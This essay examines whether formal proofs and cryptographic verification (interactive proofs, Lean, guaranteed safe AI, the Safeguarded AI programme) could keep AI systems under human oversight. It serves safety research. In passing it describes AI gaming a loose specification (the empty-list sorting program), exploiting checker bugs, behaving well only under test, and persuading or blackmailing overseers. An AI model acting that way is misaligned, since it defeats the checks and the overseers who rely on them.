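# Whether cryptographic verification could preserve human oversight of AI systems that people can no longer check

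## How a weak checker can test the claims of a stronger party

Cryptographic verification methods let a party with little computing power check the claims of a far stronger party without trusting it or redoing its work. Computer scientists have developed these methods since the mid-1980s. According to Skuse, in *Cryptography*, their most prominent use so far is in blockchains, where a short certificate spares each participant from checking the whole transaction history. More recently, AI safety researchers have asked whether the same methods could help people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly. These researchers call methods with this aim scalable oversight. The overseer is the person or institution that must decide whether to accept an AI system's output.

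Mathematicians have already had to make such a decision. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. He had produced the proof with the company's model Claude, and he published it only as source code for Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The code is about 17 million lines long (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), and Alpöge said that a written version ran to 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Nobody is going to read either version, yet one day after the release the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library declared full confidence in the result.

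So people accepted a piece of work that nobody had managed to produce in 167 years and that nobody could follow. It was not yet "people-understood", a term Gasarch (2026) uses in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* when discussing a different AI proof, which settled a conjecture of Erdős and Turán on evenly spaced whole numbers. Gasarch noted that this second proof was already checked in Lean and hoped that people would soon understand it too.

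Lean tests a claim by having a machine check every step of its proof. In an older method, the checker asks the stronger party questions instead of reading a proof.

### Prover and verifier

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) contrasted proofs that can be written down in a book with proofs that can be explained in class. Explaining a proof in class is much easier, because a lecturer only has to answer the questions that listeners ask, while a book has to answer every possible question in advance. The paper turned this into a mathematical model with two parties. An untrusted prover with unlimited computing power makes a claim, and a weaker verifier tests it by exchanging messages with the prover and tossing coins. The verifier gets only polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power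 of the length of the claim.

In the same year, László Babai independently proposed a closely related model in *Trading Group Theory for Randomness* (1985). *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites both papers as the origin of interactive proofs and applies the two roles to AI, with the AI model as the prover and the human as the verifier.

A proof system of this kind needs two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false claim only with a small, known probability. In the 1985 definition, for a claim of length *n*, the verifier must accept a true claim with probability at least 1 − 1/*n*ᵏ and a false one with probability at most 1/*n*ᵏ, for every *k* once *n* is large enough. Completeness only has to hold for the honest prover, while soundness has to hold against every prover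 that anyone could build.

### Telling two graphs apart

The standard illustration comes from *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, first published in 1986). A graph is a set of named points with lines between some of them. Two graphs count as the same, or isomorphic, if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. The prover claims that two given graphs are different.

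If the two graphs were the same, proving it would be easy, because the verifier could check a written renaming line by line. Proving that they are different means ruling out every possible renaming, and graphs of only 20 points have more than two quintillion. Many pairs have a shortcut, such as when one graph has more lines than the other. But Goldreich and his co-authors picked the problem because nobody knew a short written proof that would work for every pair.

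The interactive proof runs as follows.

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret and picks the first graph for heads, the second for tails.
2. The verifier shuffles the names of the points at random and sends the scrambled graph to the prover.
3. The prover says which of the two graphs it came from.
4. The verifier compares the answer with the coin. One wrong answer and the verifier rejects the claim. After 20 right answers, each with a fresh coin and a fresh shuffle, the verifier accepts.

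A tiny case shows why this works. Take four points, and let the first graph be a path, A–B–C–D. Let the second be a star, with A joined to each of the other three. Shuffling the names does not change the shape, so the prover only has to see whether some point has three lines. It will be right every time, and an honest prover with a true claim always convinces the verifier. (With four points the verifier could do this unaided. With thousands of points, and graphs chosen to look alike, it may need the prover.)

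Now suppose the claim is false because the second graph is B–D–A–C, which is also a path. The 24 ways to shuffle four names turn either graph into the same 12 paths, and each path comes from exactly two shuffles. Any path the prover receives therefore had a 1 in 12 chance of appearing after heads and the same chance after tails. Whatever strategy the prover uses, its answer is right with probability one half.

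The same holds for any two graphs that are really the same, since their scrambled copies follow the same probability distribution. A cheating prover therefore passes *m* rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ, which is 1 in 1,048,576 for 20 rounds. The rounds can run in parallel. In the original protocol, the verifier sends all the scrambled graphs in one message and the prover replies in one.

Intelligence does not help a prover cheat, because when the two graphs are the same, the scrambled graph contains no information about the coin. Even a prover a million times more capable can only guess the toss. Capability helps only a prover with a true claim, which needs a great deal of it to recognise which graph it has received. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that in their model the verifier does not need to trust the prover, or even to know what it is. The verifier has to trust only the randomness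 of its own coins.

One in a million is the chance that the verifier accepts a given false claim. The chance that an accepted claim is false is a different quantity, because it also depends on how often the prover makes false claims. If a prover submits a million false claims, the verifier will accept about one of them on average. Running more rounds reduces this risk. Forty rounds take twice as much work as 20 and lower the chance of accepting a given false claim to about one in a trillion.

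### What the example relies on

The verifier's coin tosses have to stay secret. A prover that can see them will answer correctly every time, whether or not the graphs differ, which makes the test worthless. Partial leaks also weaken the test. If the prover can predict each toss with 60% accuracy, a false claim passes 20 rounds about once in 27,000 attempts. At 90% accuracy, it passes about one time in eight.

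This protocol needs secret coin tosses, but interactive proofs in general do not. The lecture notes *Computational Complexity* say that the graph example seems to rely crucially on secret coins, and introduce Babai's version of the model, in which the prover sees every toss. Goldreich and colleagues report a later result by Goldwasser and Michael Sipser that any claim with a secret-coin interactive proof also has a public-coin one, with at most two extra messages. This disproved what Goldwasser and her co-authors had believed in 1985, that their secret-coin version could prove strictly more than Babai's.

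The example also relies on an exact claim. "Different" has a mathematical definition here, and the verifier can make randomly scrambled copies of each graph itself. But in one of the cases that Chen and colleagues use, a model writes a long legal contract. Whether each passage is correct is a matter of human judgement, and the verifier has nothing to scramble. Even with graphs, the test shows an overseer only that the two differ, not whether the difference is important. A prover would pass it with two networks of a million points that differ by a single line.

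A failed test proves little. If the prover gives a wrong answer, the verifier rejects the claim, but the graphs may still be different, because the prover may have been too weak to tell them apart or may have chosen to fail. The test only guards against accepting false claims. Someone who wants to establish that the graphs are the same needs a separate proof, such as the renaming that turns one graph into the other.

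### Statistical and computational soundness

The graph protocol has statistical soundness, which means it is sound against every prover, however much computing power the prover has. Many systems used in practice have only computational soundness, which means they are sound against provers that cannot solve some mathematical problem assumed to be hard. Goldreich and his co-authors reserve the word "proof" for the first kind and follow other cryptographers in calling the second an "argument". They say that fooling the verifier of an argument is infeasible but not impossible.

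Factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply together to give a large number, is a typical hard problem. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* uses it to illustrate the gap between finding an answer and checking it, on which online encryption depends. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, but checking them takes one multiplication. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which was still open on 3 December 2026.

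The two kinds of soundness offer very different guarantees. When the two graphs are the same, no message could improve a cheating prover's odds. In a computationally sound system, a convincing proof of a false claim may exist, and the system guarantees only that nobody can find it in a reasonable time. The verifier therefore relies on an assumption about what the prover cannot do, even though the prover knows more than the verifier.

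The two kinds also respond differently to new discoveries. If someone found a fast way to compare graphs, the graph protocol would remain sound but become pointless, since the verifier could do the comparison alone. (Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists about a hundred families of results that an OpenAI model had produced by early October 2026 in theoretical computer science and nearby fields, and a fast way to compare graphs is not among them.) A fast way to factor, however, would let a prover forge proofs in any system whose soundness rests on factoring.

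People accept the weaker guarantee mostly because it allows shorter proofs. Yael Tauman Kalai, a cryptographer who co-wrote *How to Avoid Debate*, explains the trade-off in a Quanta Magazine interview, *The Cryptographer Who Ensures We Can Trust Our Computers*. Proofs that a computation is correct are typically very long, and in general nobody can shorten them without giving something up. Cryptographic tools can replace them with short certificates that are extremely hard to fake, provided that the underlying problem really is hard.

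### Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs, SNARKs and formal proofs

A commitment is a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The data might be a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Proofs of which model produced an output start with a commitment to those weights. Since the string is much shorter than the data, other data with the same string must exist, so the commitment binds its maker only as long as nobody can find such data.

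A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), the journal version of the 1985 paper, defines it in nearly those words. A proof passes the formal test if the verifier could have generated the same conversation without the prover. The graph protocol comes close to passing. An honest verifier gets back only its own coin tosses, but a dishonest one could send a third graph and learn which of the two it matches.

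A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short cryptographic proof, sent as a single message, that a computation was correct. As an argument, it has computational soundness. Kalai points out that anyone can check a SNARK and pass it on, whereas an interactive proof convinces only the person who took part. Somebody who later reads the record of the graph test, for example, cannot rule out that the verifier told the prover the coin tosses.

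A formal proof is written so that a program can check every step. Checking it requires no randomness, no interaction with the prover, and no understanding of the idea behind the argument. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that a Lean proof certifies correctness well beyond the level journals normally demand.

The Riemann proof also shows that a person still has to check what the formal statement means. Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask of any such proof, which Torres presents alongside the checks that followed. They were whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem it states, whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel (the small program that does the checking), and whether the formal statement says the same thing as the conjecture that mathematicians care about. Lean cannot check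 the last of these, but reading the statement and comparing it with the conjecture is a far shorter job than reading 17 million lines.

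## The case for relying on proofs instead of human judgement

After Lean accepted the Riemann proof, people still had to compare the formal statement with the conjecture. Relying on proofs would extend this division of labour beyond mathematics. People decide what to require of an AI system. The AI does the work and proves that the result meets the requirement. A small program then checks the proof, so nobody has to follow the work or trust the AI.

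The usual alternative to proof is to test a system and have people judge the results. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, object that tests can find failures but cannot show that none remain. They note that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. They draw a parallel with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. That is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, because bridges have to withstand wind and rivers, not people deliberately looking for weaknesses.

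### Five conditions

Suppose an electricity company wants an AI to write the login software for the computers that run its grid, and the company's safety officer oversees the AI. The AI delivers the software with a proof that nobody can log in without valid credentials. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives this requirement as an example of one that is easy to write formally. The officer can rely on the proof if five conditions hold.

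1. The company can state exactly what it wants.
2. The AI can produce the proof at a bearable cost.
3. The checker is simple enough to trust.
4. The proof concerns the system that actually runs.
5. The guarantee holds against a prover cleverer than the checker.

Together, these conditions are enough for the officer to rely on proofs. If the checker works as intended and no prover can fool it, any claim it accepts is true as written. If the proof concerns the running system, the claim is true of the software on the grid computers. If the claim also expresses what the company wanted, that software has the properties the company wanted. And if proofs are practical to produce, the officer can insist on one every time.

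The conclusion follows only if every condition holds. The formal statement might count anyone who has clicked a password-reset link as holding valid credentials. The checker might have a bug. The company might prove one version of the software and install the next one. The AI might find a trick that the checker's designers missed. In each of these cases the officer sees an accepted proof, just as they would if every condition held. The officer can see a failure only when a proof takes too many resources to produce, because then no proof arrives and they have to refuse the software or go back to judging it themselves.

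Doubts about the conditions also add up. An officer who is 95% sure of each of the four conditions other than cost, and treats them as independent, can be only about 81% sure that the guarantee applies. A longer or more careful proof would not raise that figure.

### How far the conditions hold

The labour needed to verify software has changed the most. SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a June 2026 letter by Nora Ammann of the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, says that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. The letter also cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which off-the-shelf AI models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Those figures are already old, and the Riemann proof shows how far AI had come by November 2026.

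Tegmark and Omohundro had predicted such progress because finding a proof is a search problem. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, while the time to check one grows only in proportion to its length. Splitting a proof into parts therefore greatly reduces the search. If every step offers two choices, a 40-step proof has about a trillion candidates, while two 20-step proofs have about two million between them.

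Progress has been slower outside mathematics and software. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, notes that anyone can download an OpenAI model's proofs of ten open problems and check them in minutes, but that engineering, biotechnology and defence lag behind. Taylor, who runs Axiomatic AI and earlier helped set up the US government's AI testing centre, wants public tests for those fields that include formal checks.

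A proof checker can be short enough for people to read. Tegmark and Omohundro mention one for Metamath, a system for writing formal mathematics, that takes 300 lines of Python. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that people need not understand the AI system or even the proof, as long as they understand the checker. Mathematicians have used checkers such as Lean's kernel for years, but they seldom try to cheat, whereas an AI trained to get proofs accepted will benefit from any bug it stumbles on. Ammann's letter therefore lists proof checkers among the software most worth verifying.

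Even so, a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview by ARIA, the British research agency that funds Safeguarded AI, David Dalrymple explains that code can pass tests by handling only the cases they contain, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

Some practical evidence suggests that proofs hold up against attackers. Between 2012 and 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the HACMS programme, which produced formally verified flight-control software, including for a crewed helicopter. According to Ammann's letter, expert red teams hired to attack the software could not break it, but these attackers were human. Dalrymple and colleagues also report that attackers have broken other formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs were about the programs, which ran on chips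 that did not behave as the proofs assumed.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no prover can prove a mathematical falsehood, however much more intelligent it is than the checker. This is true of formal proofs if the checker is correct and the axioms are consistent, but not of cryptographic proofs that are only computationally sound.

### Replacing the network, or bounding its behaviour

Tegmark and Omohundro want the strictest version of the regime. Hardware would run powerful AI only as proof-carrying code, which comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. The idea comes from George Necula's 1998 thesis. They expect that the code would generally not be a neural network, since the inside of a language model looks too messy to verify. Neural networks would do the learning, and AI would then turn what they had learned into ordinary software, either by writing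 it directly or by analysing how the trained network works. People would keep control of the specification. AI could write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof.

They illustrate the effect with a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The group needs a design program, a data centre, a DNA synthesiser and drones. None would operate without a proof of safety, so the group would have to get past all four checks.

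The paper also argues that this is the only path that guarantees control. It starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in all models has a proof. It then reasons that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, which a powerful hostile AI may well find. This is correct but less useful than it sounds. Checking every state of a finite machine would count as a proof, but the number of states of a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 2.4 billion digits. A perfectly safe system may therefore have no proof short enough for anyone to find, and an overseer would know only that nobody had produced a proof, not whether one exists.

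Dalrymple and colleagues describe a broader family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI. The AI can remain an unreadable network, as long as someone can establish a guarantee about what it does. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm, and it needs three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification, given the world model.

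One of their examples is an AI that translates old programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to have none of the security flaws on a given list. The world model covers which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. For a self-driving car, the specification is a ranked set of rules, and the world model has to include weather, pedestrians and other drivers.

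The paper grades each part by how much safety it would bring if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | No model, because the specification covers every possible world (5) |
| Specification (0–7) | None | Hand-written rules for a limited safety property (3) | Everything that people might want, in all contexts (7) |
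| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | An automated tool that keeps searching for inputs that cause failures (4) | A sound bound on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

The proposal calls for a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. Level 9 is considered sufficient for formal proofs under the proposal, because a simple program can check a proof too long for a person to read. The levels can differ within one system, so engineers could model a sensor rigorously and the people around it only loosely.

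However, a high level in one column does not make up for a low level in another. If the world model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step, then by the paper's formula, a flawless proof covering 1,000 steps supports only about 37% confidence that the system will behave as proved.

Some people doubt that any of this would work for general AI. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought that a provably safe design would need an infeasible amount of computing power, and that the next revision of physics might make its proof irrelevant. On physics, Dalrymple and colleagues reasonably reply that current theories are reliable within known limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within them. On computing power, AI has since made proofs about software much easier to write, but nobody has produced anything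 like a safety proof for a general AI system acting in the open world.

### The analogy with cryptography

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) was founded in August 2026 by Shafi Goldwasser, who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs; the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start it. They base their case on the history of cryptography. Early ciphers, they say, were ad hoc, and people repeatedly broke and patched them. Modern cryptography started when researchers defined security and invented schemes that met the definition under explicit mathematical assumptions. RESI hopes to do the same for AI far more capable than people, with safety properties that designers specify in advance and can analyse before deployment.

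The founders have experience turning vague ideas into precise definitions. "Revealing nothing" was a vague phrase until Goldwasser and her co-authors turned it into a formal test. RESI calls such definitions "unexpected", so the lack of a definition of safe AI today is not strong evidence that nobody will ever find one.

But a cipher's goal is easier to define than harm. A cipher has to keep an eavesdropper from learning the message, which can be defined using only messages, keys and computing power. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate, with edge cases where people dispute whether anyone was harmed. A clever definition can remove confusion, but it cannot settle a disagreement about values. The analogy therefore works best for narrow goals that resemble secrecy, such as keeping intruders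 out of a computer.

Cryptographers could also abandon old ciphers they couldn't prove secure and design new ones that suited a proof. AI companies, by contrast, train their models and find out afterwards what the models can do. Tegmark and Omohundro would also start again, by replacing networks with ordinary code. RESI may be heading the same way, since its possible first topics include modular architectures. Whether a replacement could match the network's abilities is an open question, but Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance because they think networks are special in how they learn, not in how they run.

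RESI calls its project a bet. It plans to study whether guarantees survive when engineers combine parts into larger systems of models, tools, people and institutions, but it has not yet settled its working groups' topics. On its website, RESI answers the question of whether the approach is fast enough with "It has to be". Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports on a similar venture from September 2026, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which aims to quantify AI risks. Both projects are too new to count as evidence for relying on proofs instead of human judgement.

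### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest established test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. Under Dalrymple's design, powerful AI would affect the world only through a "gatekeeper", a system that required mathematical guarantees. The programme was meant to show that this could work in places such as power grids, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

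The programme has since scaled back those plans. Its revised thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), attributes this to AI improving faster than the programme's designers had expected and to timely international agreement on gatekeepers becoming less likely.

The speed of AI progress made part of the programme unnecessary. ARIA had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI for the proof work. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple said he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire most of the needed skills anyway. ARIA put the money into tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs instead. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, events also refuted the programme's hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly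 available.

The remaining work is narrower and more practical. Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million, and their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and an independent red team attacks what they build in each sprint. In its call for these projects, ARIA (2026) promises proof that a system's behaviour "is confined to its specification". ARIA's *Funded projects* page also lists theory teams still at work, including one at Oxford on the formal certification of AI agents, and a rolling call for more cybersecurity proposals. That call offers each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice.

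So the programme has moved towards the cases where the five conditions are easiest to meet, which seems sensible. Software has exact requirements, and AI is getting good at proving that software meets them. But the move leaves the original question open, since verifying a firewall does not show that anyone could verify the AI that helped to write it.

### What remains for people to do

At the electricity company, the safety officer would approve a formal statement and a list of assumptions about attackers and hardware instead of reviewing login code. Ammann describes the same shift more broadly, with trust concentrating in the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI produces more of the proofs. People therefore have to audit both carefully. The programme is funding tools that would show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, but much of this help would come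 from AI. An officer who depends on an AI to explain the specification is trusting it about something the proof does not cover.

The officer also has evidence but not necessarily the power to act on it. If the next version of the software fails its check, the company could install it anyway. To prevent this, Tegmark and Omohundro propose chips that cannot run code unless it carries a valid proof. They compare the arrangement to drug approval, except that enforcement would be automatic. Whoever writes the chips' rules would then hold the power, and Tegmark and Omohundro suggest further rules, such as voting procedures, for changing them. All makers of powerful hardware would have to take part, and Safeguarded AI has stopped counting on that sort of agreement. Ammann writes that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". Taylor suggests a more modest measure,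 in which US federal agencies could refuse to buy AI systems that come without evidence of which constraints were checked, and how.

There is a good case that relying on proofs is still oversight. The officer still decides whether to accept the system, and one decision about a specification governs every later output, including the millions that nobody would ever have read. Inspectors of buildings and medicines largely work this way. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that advanced AI will be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people. Replacing the person who approves each output with a 300-line checker removes a target for that pressure.

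However, a person who looks at outputs can notice something that nobody thought to forbid. A proof checker would miss this because it tests only the property in the specification. ARIA describes its goal as using AI safely in fields that "currently require human-in-the-loop oversight", which sounds more like a substitute for oversight than a form of it. Ammann also worries about whether institutions could adopt the technology without losing the channels through which people now hold them accountable.

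The objection is strongest if approval happens only once. An officer who signs a specification and then receives accepted proofs is certifying a product. To oversee it, the officer also needs the authority to reopen the specification after an incident, the authority to shut the system down, and a way to learn when the assumptions stop holding. The Safeguarded AI thesis partly addresses the last need by calling for monitors that compare incoming observations with the mathematical model while a system runs and alert people when the two diverge.

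## Writing the specification that a proof is measured against

A proof checker will not detect an error in the specification that the safety officer approves. This is the main objection to relying on proofs, and a program that sorts a list of numbers can illustrate it.

### Specifying a sorting program

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The proof takes one line, and any correct checker will accept it. An AI rewarded for accepted proofs has a reason to write this program, since proving that a real sorting program meets the specification takes more work.

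The formal specification must also require the output to be a permutation of the input, in which each item appears exactly as often as before. Requiring only that the two lists contain the same items could still let a program turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2, because every number in either list also appears in the other. For a list of numbers, the order and permutation requirements together allow only one output.

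Small changes to the task call for new clauses in the specification. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the program must sort the items in every third position and leave the others where they are. One of the specification's three clauses requires the other items to stay in place. Without that clause, a program that sorts the whole list would pass.

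A specification can fix a program's output and still allow unwanted behavior. A sorting program might try every possible order until it finds the right one, which for 20 items could take 77 years at a billion orders a second. It might delete the file that the list came from, or email a copy to a stranger. If it finishes early whenever the list is already in order, anyone who times it learns something about the list. Secrecy is especially awkward to specify because no single run reveals the leak. The requirement has to compare runs, for instance by stating that any two lists of the same length must take the same time.

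People can add each of these requirements only once they have thought of it. Let *W* be the set of behaviours that people would accept, *S* the set that the specification allows, and *P* the set that the program can produce. A proof establishes that *P* lies inside *S*. The overseer wants *P* to lie inside *W*, which follows if *S* lies inside *W*. A specification can therefore be stricter than people need and still be safe, although it will reject some good programs. A specification that is too loose is dangerous because it allows behaviours outside *W*. The loosest specification assumes something that no input can satisfy, so every program passes it.

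A proof can fail to guarantee what people wanted in three ways. The formal statement may not express their intent, the mathematical model may not match the physical world, or the proved part of the system may depend on parts that nobody has proved.

### The proved part and the parts around it

The company's login program needs other code to pass it the password, read the disk and send messages over the network. This code is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. The trusted base also includes the specification, the checking tools and the hardware.

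Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). These systems keep copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives a crash. The researchers found 16 bugs.

| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
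|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, and failed when it got half of one |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a Chapar example repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the program searching for proofs had crashed |
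| Proved protocols | 0 | None |

The other specification bug was in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and if the request is to raise a power station's output by 10 megawatts, carrying it out twice adds 20. IronFleet's code detected and dropped duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correct behaviour did not cover duplicates. Even experts can disagree about what a specification should require.

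Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, which is good evidence for proof. They found 12 in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems. The counts are not directly comparable, since the unverified systems had more features and far more users, but protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to get right. The paper attributes the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy, because a proved component misbehaves only if the programmer makes a mistake and a matching mistake in the specification or tools hides it.

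A specification may also cover only the core of a design, as *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* argues about Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses. The article, by Antithesis, which sells software testing, credits Raft's formal specification with preventing a great many bugs, but finds that real implementations are only as reliable as their programmers' assumptions.

### The model and the physical world

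Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the navigation system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool examined every state the design could reach with permitted inputs. This ruled out one class of design error, but not a short circuit, a torn parachute or a gust of wind.

Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that the dangers people most want to rule out depend almost entirely on this outside world. To prove that Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesiser will never make anything harmful, for example, someone would need a model of what any DNA sequence could do inside a human body, and data about the body in question. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody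 can deduce from physics alone. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that such a proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Supporters reply that people build safe bridges without simulating every atom. Engineers have design rules, and an AI could prove that its bridge follows them. A proof can also bound what a system does without predicting it in detail, just as the energy of a pendulum limits how high it can swing.

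But a designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably follow every written rule and still find a combination of loads and materials that the people who wrote the rules never considered. An untrusted AI might be such a designer. Nobody has found a bound on harm to people comparable to the pendulum's.

The same difficulty appears even when everything involved is a computer. To prove that the login software keeps intruders out, the company needs a model of the software and of what attackers can send it. To prove that the software can never damage any other machine on the internet, the company would need a model of all those machines, including flaws that nobody has discovered. The critics seem right about the second kind of claim, but their argument is much weaker against claims about what the software itself does.

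One response is therefore to require proofs only for bounded tasks. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, Max von Hippel, who co-founded a company that automates formalisation, proposes giving an AI a task such as writing a calculator app and requiring a proof that the result has no vulnerabilities or unintended behaviour. He admits that this would not stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon, because the method applies only to what people can prove or disprove. Hatfield-Dodds also likes the idea of AI producing verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

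Narrowing a requirement changes what a proof of it guarantees. For example, a DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that its software refuses any order containing 50 consecutive letters of the DNA sequence of any pathogen on a list of known ones. This claim can be proved without biology because it is only about strings of letters, but it offers no protection against a pathogen missing from the list.

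### From plain language to a formal statement

As with the Riemann proof, Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what somebody meant. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, imagine an AI that has to formalise "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and writes "prime" instead of "odd". The statement about primes is also true, so Lean accepts a proof of it.

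Definitions can hide subtler errors. A textbook might define *n* as the smallest number with some property without showing that any number has it. In Lean's main library, the smallest member of an empty set of whole numbers is 0 by convention, so the translated definition compiles even if no such number exists, and Lean accepts theorems about it.

Bastounis and his co-authors prove that no AI can always tell whether such a definition makes sense. This would hold even if the AI could solve the halting problem, the unsolvable task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. A perfect automatic translator is therefore impossible, but a translator could still handle ordinary cases well and decline the ones it cannot settle.

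Translation has improved quickly. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced Lean code that compiled for 87% of them, but two AI judges accepted only 58% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections, so more than a quarter of the translations that compiled differed in meaning from the original statements.

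GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did far better with one attempt and no tools. One of the same judges accepted 83% of the statements for each model, and a closer review by other AI models classed only 4 of the 54 rejections as translation errors. The true error rates may be higher because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted. Both models may also have seen the textbooks during training.

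Research papers seem to be harder. For *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, experts had to revise 31% of the formal theorem statements that AI had helped to draft, but only 15% of the formal proofs. One would expect this difference if AI can use the checker to correct a proof but not a statement.

Measuring how well AI specifies programs is harder. Yang and colleagues tested AI-written specifications against outputs known to be right or wrong. They asked an AI to prove that each specification allows the right outputs, then looked for proofs that it also allows wrong ones. The best model of late 2025 passed on 28% of 164 small programming problems. Even for specifications written by human experts, the AI could prove that all the right outputs were allowed on only 30% of the problems. The low score therefore reflects the difficulty of the proofs more than the quality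 of the specifications.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, asked models to write a specification from a plain-language requirement and a program that did not meet it, without telling them the program was faulty. A faithful specification should make verification fail. The models produced a well-formed specification that automatic tests classed as faithful for only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs. The researchers had turned off extended reasoning, so the models can probably do better.

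For an overseer, the worst outcome is a specification that lets a faulty program pass. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, this happened for 33 of the 903 programs. In 27 of those cases, the specification had copied the bug from the program.

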